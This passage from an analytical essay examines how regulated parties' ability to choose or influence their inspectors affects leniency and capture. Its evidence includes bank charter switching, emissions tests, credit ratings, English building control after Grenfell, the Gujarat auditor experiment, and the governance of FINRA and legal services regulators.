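Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched regulators also failed more often. Rezende considers the results consistent with regulators competing for banks by rating new arrivals more generously than similar banks they already supervise. The finding on failures is only a correlation. Banks with hidden problems may have been especially keen to switch, but even then their ratings did not reflect the risk.

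Rosen and Rezende may both be right, because being able to switch regulators helps well-run banks get away from lazy examiners and badly run banks get away from alert ones. Neither result shows which kind of bank switches more, and a ban on all switching would keep both kinds with their current regulators.

Banks still weigh their choice of regulator, and Alix (2026), in *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?*, reports that more of them are considering a change of charter as they revisit their growth plans. Mark Kanaly, a lawyer quoted in the article, says bankers do not see one regulator as better or worse than another. That may be true of many banks, but a bank looking for a lenient regulator would be unlikely to say so.

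### Inspectors whose customers want a pass

The effect of competition should be easier to see among private inspectors who depend on fees than among public bank supervisors, because private inspectors have fewer aims besides keeping their clients.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities. Drivers choose where to have their cars tested, and most want to pass as cheaply and quickly as they can. When a car passes that should have failed, its pollution mostly affects other people.

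Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers they failed, which gives them a motive for leniency. The study tests the effect of choice much more directly than the studies of bank examiners and investment advisers, because it compares facilities that do the same job but have different numbers of rivals. It was not an experiment, and facilities may cluster where people drive newer, cleaner cars, but that would not explain why failed customers were more likely to go elsewhere.

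Bennett and colleagues argue that the danger of lenient inspection is greatest where garages have limited room to compete on price. If a garage cannot win customers by charging less, an easy test is one of the few ways left to attract them. A government that fixes inspection fees to prevent corner-cutting could therefore make leniency worse.

Credit ratings offer a test with much more sophisticated users. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the grade, but the borrower usually pays for it. Moody's and S&P dominated this business until Fitch became a substantial competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used Fitch's growth to study what happened to the other two agencies' ratings.

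Those ratings went up, but Becker and Milbourn found that they became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. They also matched market yields less closely. A bond's yield is the return investors demand for holding it, so it reflects their own view of the risk. Both findings count against the explanation that ratings rose simply because borrowers had become safer. The decline in the ratings' quality coincided with Fitch's growth, though other changes in the same period may have contributed.

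A rating agency has reason to protect its reputation only while that reputation brings in extra profit, and a new rival can reduce that profit. Competition can therefore weaken the incentive to rate accurately even in credit ratings, where reputation should be most likely to protect quality because professional investors use ratings constantly and eventually learn who defaulted. This may not be true of every kind of rating. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which examines ratings of governments, identifies circumstances in which any tendency to inflate ratings for market share weakens.

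Competition can also improve conduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a study which found that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only for those that faced competition. The investment advisers fit this pattern, since those with less competition responded more to weaker oversight.

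These findings are compatible with the emissions study because competition gives paying customers more of what they want. Investors want honest advisers, as the public does, and have reason to leave dishonest ones. A driver with a dirty car wants to pass the inspection, which is not what the public wants.

### English building control and the Grenfell Tower fire

Building control is the check that construction work meets legal minimum standards. Inspectors assess plans, visit the site at intervals and issue a certificate at the end. In England, the person who commissions the work can usually choose between the local authority and a private company. The people who later live in the building have no say in that choice and may not discover a mistake for decades.

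The Building Act 1984 introduced this choice to improve efficiency, according to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government appointed to review the system. At first the National House Building Council (NHBC) was the only private alternative. Others joined after a new approval scheme opened in 1997, and about 80 companies now compete with close to 250 local authority services. In 2012 and 2013 the government removed several of the points at which builders had to notify the local authority so that it could inspect. The panel thinks this probably made it easier for clients to buy fewer or less intrusive visits than the work needed.

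In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in 2024, criticised building control along with much of the construction industry. As the panel quotes it, the Inquiry found that private inspectors had "a commercial incentive to acquire and retain clients", which conflicted with their duty to the public. Competition had created a similar conflict for local authorities. Many clients, contractors and even architects had come to treat building control mainly as a source of advice and help.

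The local authority, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, not a private competitor, was responsible for building control on Grenfell Tower's refurbishment, so this was not simply a case of a client choosing a lenient inspector. If competition contributed to the failure there, it did so by changing how public inspectors behaved. The failure may also have had causes unrelated to competition. The panel notes that the Inquiry found a conflict of interest in an authority that leads building projects and also inspects them. It adds that an inspection service without enough staff or experience can miss problems, or the rest of the authority may ignore its advice.

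The Inquiry had more direct evidence about private bodies that needed to keep customers. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the Inquiry's finding that the NHBC had failed to keep its building control work "essentially regulatory" and free from commercial pressure. The Inquiry also criticised the British Board of Agrément, which certifies construction products, for issuing misleading certificates for K15, a type of insulation, and Reynobond 55, a cladding panel. It blamed inadequate expertise among the board's staff, but traced the underlying problem to a conflict between attracting customers and examining their products rigorously. These findings concern particular organisations and don't show how often the same organisations would have failed without competitors.

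The panel describes how competition can weaken day-to-day inspection. Private companies can set fees too low to pay for proper oversight, while regulations limit what local authorities can charge. Private inspectors cannot issue compliance or stop notices, so they have to hand a project back to the local authority if a serious breach needs formal action. The panel heard that some may delay doing this to avoid damaging a commercial relationship. An inspector who insists on enforcement can lose the client, much as a garage can lose a driver whose car it fails.

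The panel heard of standard houses and extensions that inspectors visited only on completion, when structural defects were already hidden. Much of its evidence came from a four-week call for submissions, meetings with organisations and visits to inspectors. It also found that existing data do not reliably record inspections, outcomes or enforcement, so nobody can yet say whether buildings inspected by private companies turn out worse than those inspected by local authorities. The panel's account of the incentives is persuasive, but it does not estimate the harm.

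Ending competition would not by itself relieve the shortage of building inspectors. Data from the Building Safety Regulator suggest that England needs about 2,000 more than it has, and 1,500 may retire by 2035.

The NHBC also sells warranties on new homes, so it may have to pay for defects that its own inspectors miss. This makes it a partial test of whether financial responsibility keeps an inspector strict. The panel thinks that combining warranties with inspection should, on the face of it, encourage builders to get the work right the first time. But it also heard that warranty sales can subsidise cheap building control, and that combined inspections may lack independent challenge. The Inquiry's criticism of the NHBC suggests that providing a warranty is not enough to stop commercial pressure from affecting inspections. One possible reason is that a warranty covers the cost of repairs,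 which is much less than the harm from a fatal fire.

### Taking away the choice

The panel's main recommendation is to stop clients from choosing their regulator. Fewer, larger public bodies would take over the legal duties of local authorities and assign work to inspectors according to risk, competence and capacity. Private companies could still do inspections. England would move from competing regulators towards assigned ones, while keeping many inspectors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly stopped factories from choosing their own environmental auditors.

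During a transition, clients could state a preference, but the new public body would decide. The panel also sees possible benefits in standard fees and asks the government to consider mandatory inspections at key stages. The emissions study suggests that the order of these reforms matters. If every inspector charged the same while clients' preferences still counted, inspectors would have more reason to compete by being lenient. Mandatory inspections would stop them from offering fewer visits, but they could still overlook problems they saw. Independent allocation would remove most of the incentive to do so.

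Most clients can still choose their building inspector. In its response to the *Building Control Independent Panel report*, the UK government (2026) accepted the panel's diagnosis and promised further analysis, with consultation where necessary. In July 2026 it agreed with the panel's principles, according to Mondaq's *Government Responds To Single Construction Regulator Consultation*. The government intends to create a single construction regulator to oversee buildings, products and professions, but does not expect to begin before 2028. On 20 October 2026 the minister Florence Eshalomi said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Sewers*, 2026) that a full response to the panel's recommendations would come "in due course" and that the government had made £55 million available to build up the inspection workforce.

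The Building Safety Act 2022 made the Building Safety Regulator the only building control authority for higher-risk buildings. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) defines these as buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes. Developers of this high-rise housing can no longer look for an easier inspector, but they also cannot switch to another if the regulator is slow.

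The regulator has often been very slow. The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* reports that a House of Lords committee found delays "far beyond" the legal time limits. The committee's chair, Baroness Taylor of Bolton, said that delaying vital repairs does not improve safety, which is a fair point when the repairs include removing dangerous cladding. The committee also blamed unclear guidance, poor applications and a shortage of inspectors, so the lack of competition is at most part of the explanation. Inside Housing's *BSR proposes scheme exempting fire doors from gateway process* reports that decision times for repair schemes later nearly halved, to around 18 weeks for the most recent applications, although a backlog remained.

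Banks can leave a slow or obstructive supervisor, but they can also leave a strict one. Developers of high-rise housing cannot switch regulators to avoid strict scrutiny, but they cannot escape delays either. Under the panel's proposal, clients for other buildings would also be unable to leave a slow public body, so that body's performance would depend on its staffing, its funding and whoever holds it to account.

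### Hospitals that choose their accreditor

American hospitals can also choose who reviews them, but researchers have found little sign that the choice affects patients. A hospital can have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor, the largest of which is The Joint Commission. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,400 hospitals using a sample of more than 4.2 million of their patients. Private bodies had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, including 2,847 accredited by The Joint Commission. State agencies had reviewed the other 1,063 between 2014 and 2017.

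Commins (2018) reports in *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. Accredited hospitals had only slightly lower 30-day readmission rates for 15 common conditions. Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission also fared no better than those at the roughly 490 hospitals accredited by other private bodies.

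This is evidence against the prediction that hospitals under some accreditors will be visibly more dangerous than hospitals under others, but it is much weaker evidence that choice does no harm. The study compares only hospitals that can all choose their accreditor. If competition had lowered every accreditor's standards by the same amount, their hospitals would still look alike. The emissions study avoids this problem by comparing places with more competitors to places with fewer.

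Hospitals also differ in ways that are hard to measure, and their choice of accreditor may depend on how good they already are. A strict accreditor might attract confident hospitals or troubled ones that want help. The comparison could therefore miss a real effect of the accreditor or show one that doesn't exist.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, also objects that accreditation cannot improve every aspect of care, so a study should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. An inspector who makes a hospital store medicines more safely may prevent serious injuries without noticeably changing overall mortality. But patients and governments often justify accreditation by its effect on patients' health, so finding no effect on mortality in such a large sample is still informative. It may mean that accreditors are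 equally good, or that none of them much affects whether patients survive.

### When leniency pays

The inspector's side of the bargain helps to explain why competition mattered so much in emissions testing and credit ratings. Suppose a customer deserves to fail. Let *v* be the future profit from keeping that customer, and *q* the chance that the customer will leave after failing. Let *d* be the chance that somebody catches a wrongful pass, and *F* what it would then cost the inspector in fines, lost licences and reputation. An inspector who cares only about money will pass the customer when

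*qv* > *dF*.

Suppose a customer is worth £40 to an inspector, and a wrongful pass would cost the inspector £10,000 if discovered, which happens once in 1,000 cases. The expected penalty is £10. In a town with one other inspector, perhaps 10% of failed customers leave, so failing a customer loses the inspector £4 on average. That is less than the penalty, so the inspector fails the customer. In a town with many inspectors, 50% might leave, which raises the average loss to £20 and makes a wrongful pass more profitable. Catching one wrongful pass in 400 would raise the expected penalty to £25 and make honesty more profitable again.

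Having more rivals raises *q*, as Bennett and colleagues' finding about lost customers suggests. Assigning inspectors brings *q* close to zero, which is the logic behind the panel's proposal, and doesn't require changing the number of inspectors. Better checks raise *d*, but they are hard to arrange when a mistake takes twenty years to appear, as a structural defect may. Many inspectors stay honest even when it costs them money, but the panel found that English building control relies too heavily on their honesty.

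The cases differ in whether the inspected party could leave and in who would pay for a lenient decision.

| Setting | Could the inspected party go elsewhere? | Who bears much of the cost of a mistake? | Evidence of leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions tests | Yes | People who breathe the pollution | More with more competitors |
| Credit ratings | Yes | Investors | More after a third agency grew |
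| Banks changing charter | Yes | Depositors, insurers and taxpayers | Better ratings after a move |
| State banks in rotation | Not between examinations | Depositors, insurers and taxpayers | More under state examiners |
| English building control | Yes, for most buildings | Later owners and residents | Inquiry findings and testimony |
| US hospital accreditation | Yes | Patients | No clear difference between accreditors |

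The clearest evidence that choice leads to leniency comes from emissions tests and credit ratings, where the inspected party usually pays the inspector and can switch to another, and where others bear much of the harm from a mistake. The same conditions hold for most building work in England, so the panel's concern is reasonable even without good data on defects. Hospitals fit the pattern less well, because a hospital that harms its patients may lose money and its reputation, which gives it reasons to stay safe whichever accreditor it chooses.

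Leniency also has causes other than choice. State bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones even when the bank could not choose between them, and complaints against investment advisers rose most where the state regulators had the fewest resources. A country that replaced competing regulators with a single one could still have lenient regulation if that regulator had too few inspectors.

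## Capture: how the number of regulators changes who influences them

A regulator may go easy on firms because it has too few inspectors, as some American states probably did for investment advisers. Its staff may instead have made an honest mistake, or the firms may have captured it, meaning that they found a way to make it serve them. More inspectors would help with a shortage and better methods would help with mistakes, but a captured regulator could have both and still serve the industry.

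### Telling capture from error, shortage and consultation

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), define capture as a repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through "the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest required and show that the industry caused regulation to depart from it. On this definition, state bank examiners who were lenient because they feared harming local lending were not captured, unless the banks had encouraged that fear.

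A regulator making honest mistakes should wrongly refuse some firms and wrongly pass others. A staff shortage is harder to tell from capture because it also produces leniency, since inspectors can't find problems at firms they never visit. But a shortage should weaken the supervision of most firms, while capture should be most visible among firms with the most to gain or the best connections.

Consultation causes the most arguments. Regulators have to talk to firms because firms often know best what a rule would cost and whether it would work. In June 2026 FINRA, the American stockbroking regulator, released a review of its enforcement work by two outside experts. According to The National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*, their 24 recommendations would address many of the firms' longstanding complaints. For example, FINRA would consult a firm before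 demanding information from it, and could no longer investigate some violations more than five years old. Comment letters and direct talks with firms and trade associations also shaped FINRA's agenda for new rules, according to Mondaq's *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On ‘FINRA Forward’* (2026).

None of this proves capture. A firm that gets the same demand from two departments has a fair complaint, and removing the duplication does not harm investors. The time limit is more doubtful, because it would give firms more certainty but let some misconduct go unpunished. It would help to know whether investors had an equal chance to object, and how often FINRA listens to the firms and then decides against them.

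### One target or several

The economist George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why regulators so often favour the industries they regulate. A rule that keeps out newcomers may be worth millions to each established firm while costing each customer a few pounds a year. The firms will organise and lobby for it, but few customers will find it worth their time even to learn that it exists. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. This fits his theory, but heavier trucks may also have done more good in those states.

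Firms can influence a regulator through the money they pay it, seats on its board, its need for the industry's staff and information, and politicians. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) covers theories in which officials respond to bribes, the hope of a job, and threats. An industry with only one regulator can direct all of this at the same few people. Several regulators might protect the public better by making influence harder to gain, but this depends on how many of them a firm has to win over.

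Suppose lenient treatment is worth £900,000 to a firm, and winning over three regulators would cost £500,000, £400,000 and £200,000 in lobbying, favours and other expenses. If the first is the only regulator, the firm will pay the £500,000. If it has to win over all three, the total of £1.1 million is more than leniency is worth, so it won't try. If it can choose its regulator, it will spend £200,000 on the weakest.

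Firms sometimes want a regulator to be strict with their rivals, though. If there are three regulators, a firm can keep a rival out of the market by winning over any one of them when the rival needs approval from all three, but it has to win over all three when the rival needs only one approval.

| What the firm wants | One regulator | All three must approve | Any one of three is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
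| Leniency for itself | £500,000 | £1.1 million | £200,000 |
| Refusal of a rival | £500,000 | £200,000 | £1.1 million |

Overlapping regulators are therefore the hardest for a firm to capture if it wants to cut corners. Ogus worried mainly about professions keeping out newcomers, and competing regulators are the hardest to capture for that purpose.

The figures assume that each of the three regulators is about as hard to win over as a single one would be. But if a government creates them by splitting one regulator's staff and budget three ways, each may cost only a third as much to win over, so winning over all three would again cost a firm £500,000.

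Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) gives a reason why dividing a regulator could still help. In their model, the government pays a firm to do some work and relies on regulators to find out how cheaply the firm could do it. A regulator who finds that the firm is efficient can hide this in return for a share of the resulting overpayment. A single regulator who knows everything about the firm knows exactly how much hiding the information is worth. When two regulators each have part of the information, neither knows what the other has found, and the value of hiding one part depends on whether the other is revealed. That makes corrupt deals harder to arrange, so the government can keep the regulators honest more cheaply. The result requires that the two regulators do not collude with each other, an assumption that may not hold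 for people who meet every month.

When each firm is assigned a regulator, it needs to win over only that one. Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that an agency that regulates a single industry is especially easy to capture, since it hears from nobody with an opposing interest. A regulator for all of health care would have to listen to nurses and dentists as well as doctors, and they would often disagree. This favours one broad regulator over several narrow ones, provided that the groups are about equally strong.

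Where regulators compete for fees, a firm may not need to lobby, because it can threaten to leave. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, failed in 2008. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that the bank's fees had supplied 12 to 15% of the revenue of its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but the office took little formal action. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insured the bank's deposits but depended on the office for access to it, wanted to lower the bank's rating, and the office resisted. The fees may not explain this leniency, since the office's leaders also believed in regulating lightly. But the case shows that an overlapping regulator gives less protection if it depends on the main one for access to the firm.

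### The Gujarat experiment

Payment has the best evidence of any way to influence a regulator or inspector, because researchers have tested it in an experiment. Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants hired and paid their own auditors. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

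*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed the audit system for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

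Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75 and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, so the cluster of results just below the limit suggests that auditors were making numbers up to suit their customers.

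Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired it, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for particles, while the colleges found 14% there.

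The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, although a few extremely dirty plants in that group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall was 0.11 standard deviations. They had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, so the larger figure may be right.

Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would presumably have achieved less if the regulator had never acted on them.

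The experiment tested the changes as a package, so its results can't separate the effect of each one. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Central payment does little if the plant still picks its auditor. Random assignment also does little if the fee is too low to cover real measurements. Repeat checks alone are weak because plants would still give more work to auditors known for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. But every assigned auditor got them at the same time, so there was no comparison group.

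Gujarat had one pollution regulator and dozens of private audit firms both before and during the experiment. Audits became more honest because plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors, and the state did not need to replace the audit firms with a single inspectorate. This is good evidence for the similar change proposed for English building control, but it may carry over less well to work that is harder to check. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the results, whereas two experienced people can honestly disagree about whether a company's accounts are fair. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, while a permanent scheme would need a compulsory levy, which firms would have a strong incentive to lobby against.

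### Practitioners on the board

Central payment would have made no difference in North Carolina, where dentists controlled the board of their own regulator. Six of the eight members of the State Board of Dental Examiners were practising dentists elected by the state's dentists, and the other two were a dental hygienist and a consumer. In the 2000s beauty salons and kiosks in shopping centres began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the new providers or their suppliers to stop, and non-dentists stopped offering the service.

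The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board, and the board claimed immunity as a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and have no stake in the market. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the Court was concerned about the risk that practitioners would confuse their own interests with the state's policy, and was not questioning anyone's good faith.

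Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the board was plainly a state agency, whoever sat on it. He also pointed out that groups other than practitioners can capture an agency, which is true but does not make control by practitioners any safer. The majority's rule lets a state keep dentists on the board for their knowledge, as long as somebody else can overrule them.

In the teeth-whitening dispute, dentists used their regulator to keep out rival salons. A second dental board whose approval the salons also needed would only have given dentists another way to stop them. A competing board could have let the salons in, which would have helped or harmed customers depending on whether whitening by non-dentists was safe.

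### From NASD to FINRA

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had a similar problem on a much larger scale. It regulated stockbroking firms and also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted the prices at which they would buy and sell shares. William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Using only even eighths kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and resold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to this gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth.

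The SEC brought proceedings against NASD on 8 August 1996 (SEC, 1996). It found that NASD had investigated and enforced some of its rules inadequately and that market makers had exercised undue influence over it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The SEC also criticised NASD for pursuing market makers who failed to honour their quotes less keenly than small firms whose rapid trading annoyed the market makers. Market makers had therefore gained at the expense of investors and NASD's other members.

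NASD agreed to 14 undertakings. According to the SEC (1996), these included more public representation on its boards, professional hearing officers for disciplinary cases, and insulation of its staff from members' commercial interests. NASD had already started to reorganise on the advice of a committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, admitted in a speech that "we should have acted sooner".

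Levitt also said that NASD's board now had a majority of public directors, but NASD (1996) described the majority as "non-industry". The plan that the SEC published in July 1996 required a non-industry majority on a board of nine to 13, but only two members had to be public. The other non-industry members could have ties to companies whose shares traded on Nasdaq. An independent auditor later criticised NASD for counting outside directors of brokerage firms as public members, so the protection a public majority gives depends on how "public" is defined.

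In 2007 NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms to form FINRA. Firms that belonged to both had previously answered to two regulators with separate rulebooks. The merger required NASD's members to approve changes to its by-laws, and NASD promised each member a one-off payment of $35,000, which it described as a share of the expected savings. The SEC still supervised the combined regulator.

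Public members now have the most seats on FINRA's board. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 members, made up of 11 to 14 public members, ten industry members and the chief executive. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse the balance. Bureaucracy Times reports that the proposal would shrink the board to between 13 and 20 members and give industry one or two more seats than the public. On a board of 13, there would be seven industry members, five public members and the chief executive, so the industry members could win a vote on their own. On a board of 20, they would have ten votes and need one more.

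FINRA argues that the change would let more kinds of firm take part and make better use of industry expertise. It also argues that times have changed, since it no longer owns Nasdaq, its professional staff decide on enforcement, and members play no part in judging cases. It adds that the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA has separately applied for release from the 1996 undertaking on the make-up of its board and committees.

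Selling Nasdaq removed one serious conflict of interest, because FINRA no longer regulates the dealers on a market that it owns. But stockbroking firms still have an interest in how strictly FINRA regulates them, as dentists had in North Carolina. Independent staff and hearing officers can protect individual cases, but the board also influences rules, budgets and the choice of chief executive. The proposal would also allow industry majorities on the nominating and regulatory policy committees. FINRA says that the board appoints public members from the nominating committee's candidates. The industry could therefore end up choosing the people who are supposed to restrain it.

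FINRA's public members may have less control than their present majority suggests. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* argues that the industry has substantial control even though public members outnumber it. PIABA is an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, so it has its own interest in the question. The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* (2026) cites an analysis in which FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, while its actions against small firms rose by 27% to 103. This could mean that large firms have more influence or that small firms broke more rules, and one year's figures are not enough to tell which.

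### Borrowed expertise

Even a regulator with a public board and secure funding needs people who understand the business, and most of them have worked in it. FINRA reports that it recently appointed Dan Gallagher to its board. He was an SEC commissioner from 2011 to 2015 and now oversees legal and compliance work at the brokerage Robinhood. Moves like his may make regulators more sympathetic to firms, but they also bring in knowledge that regulators could hardly get elsewhere. According to Dal Bó's review, an official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on future employers, or may work hard to gain the expertise they want. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that the revolving door explains why some bank examiners are lenient.

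A single large regulator can train its own specialists and offer them a career, which makes it less dependent on the industry than several small regulators that each need the same scarce experts. But if its staff absorb a mistaken belief from the firms, no other regulator can challenge it. Several regulators provide that challenge only if they get their people and information from different places. Gujarat did this by having engineering colleges do the repeat checks. The colleges had the equipment and experience to measure pollution, and the rules did not allow them to audit the plants in the study, so they did not depend on those plants for business.

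### Pressure through politicians

A government can change a single regulator by replacing a few people. In 2021 the SEC removed the chairman of the PCAOB, the national audit inspector, and invited candidates for all five seats on its board. The state accountancy boards, which overlap with it, stayed as they were. A firm with influence in Washington would therefore find it easier to change national inspection than the licensing rules of 50 states. But small state boards may be easier to pressure one at a time, and removing a board's leaders isn't always capture, because voters may have elected a government to make that change.

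FINRA's critics in Congress want to go further. A bill from Representative Lisa McClain would transfer FINRA's powers to make rules, examine firms and enforce the rules to the SEC. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports McClain's objection that investors with a complaint have to use an "industry-run private justice system". Larry Shumbres, who runs a company that sells technology to financial advisers, also likes the idea of moving to the SEC, but because it has fewer rules. He worries that the SEC may be unable to enforce them, and the article notes that hundreds of its employees left last year. PIABA's *FINRA One Pager* (2026) asks Congress to give FINRA a smaller, publicly appointed board with only a minority of members from brokerage firms. It quotes the former SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who complained that FINRA does not answer to Congress, the president and the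 public as government regulators do.

Unlike a bank, a stockbroking firm that dislikes its regulator, FINRA, cannot simply switch to another. But firms can together ask Congress to replace FINRA with a regulator they expect to be more lenient, and they may find allies among people who want a stricter one. McClain's bill has made little progress, but as long as such a bill is possible, FINRA's managers have a reason to keep the firms content.

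## An oversight regulator above several: legal services in England and Wales

FINRA answers to the SEC, a large federal agency that can also act against stockbroking firms directly. The eight frontline regulators of lawyers in England and Wales answer to the Legal Services Board (LSB), which has fewer than 50 staff and no power over law firms. Three law firms have collapsed since 2023 after their regulator missed signs of trouble. People disagree about whether to blame that regulator, the LSB, or the division of regulation among eight bodies.

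### How the Legal Services Act works

In 2004, when the Law Society and the Bar Council still regulated the lawyers they represented, Sir David Clementi reviewed legal regulation and called the system a maze. The Legal Services Act 2007 made major changes in line with his recommendations. It kept the professional bodies as "approved regulators" but required them to separate regulation from representation. The Law Society is therefore still formally the approved regulator of solicitors, but the SRA regulates them. The Bar Council similarly leaves regulating barristers to the Bar Standards Board (BSB). The Ministry of Justice's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026) counts nine approved regulators instead of the usual eight, apparently because the institutes for patent attorneys and trade mark attorneys share one regulatory board.

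The Act reserves six kinds of work for authorised people: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may do other legal work, such as writing a will or advising on a dispute with an employer. Someone who gets bad advice from an unregulated business can't complain to the Legal Ombudsman or claim from a lawyers' compensation fund.

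The LSB must approve changes to the frontline regulators' rules, and it issues policy statements that those regulators must take into account. It also appoints the board that runs the Legal Ombudsman and approves the ombudsman's budget. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, appoints the LSB's chair and most of its other members, and the majority must be lay people.

The LSB is a small organisation for all this work. It had a budget of £5.7 million in 2025–26 and planned for 46.5 full-time staff the following year. Even if all of them worked on supervision, there would be fewer than five people for each of the eight regulators, the ombudsman and the solicitors' tribunal.

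### Who can change regulator

Firms can switch regulators, but individual lawyers generally can't, because their regulator depends on their professional title. A barrister can leave the BSB only by giving up practice as a barrister. A firm can move if another regulator authorises all the reserved work it does, as many conveyancing firms can. A solicitor who works for a firm regulated by the Council for Licensed Conveyancers still answers personally to the SRA, and so has two regulators.

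A professional body can also try to move all its members to another regulator at once. CILEX, the body for legal executives, has tried to transfer their regulation from its own regulatory arm to the SRA. The Legal Services Consumer Panel complains that the attempt has taken up a great deal of regulators' time and remains unresolved.

The Legal Services Board reached its mildly reassuring finding about switching by comparing the relevant regulators' rules and asking them and others how often firms switched. Neither step would have shown whether clients fared worse after their firms switched. The LSB also wanted more assurance that regulators share information when a firm applies to join one of them. This matters because the new regulator could otherwise be unaware of past complaints about the firm.

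### The Consumer Panel's case for a single regulator

The Act requires the LSB to maintain the Consumer Panel to represent clients. In July 2026 the Panel published a case for replacing all eight regulators with one. Some of its claims about how the present arrangement harms clients are stronger than others.

Its best evidence of unequal protection concerns money that a lawyer steals or can't account for. The SRA's compensation fund can pay up to £2 million, at the SRA's discretion, while other regulators offer less or have no equivalent fund. The Consumer Panel wants one scheme for all clients of regulated lawyers. This inequality is a good argument for a shared fund but a weaker one for a single regulator, since the Legal Ombudsman already handles complaints about lawyers under all eight separate regulators. Lawyers would still argue about who should pay for a shared fund. The SRA's levy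 for its own fund rose by 270% after one firm's collapse, and barristers, who aren't allowed to hold clients' money, would have little reason to share the cost.

Discipline also varies, because barristers, legal executives and costs lawyers have no equivalent of the solicitors' tribunal and use their own procedures. The Panel thinks this variation undermines fairness and public confidence. But different procedures can produce similar penalties, so comparing penalties for similar misconduct would be more persuasive.

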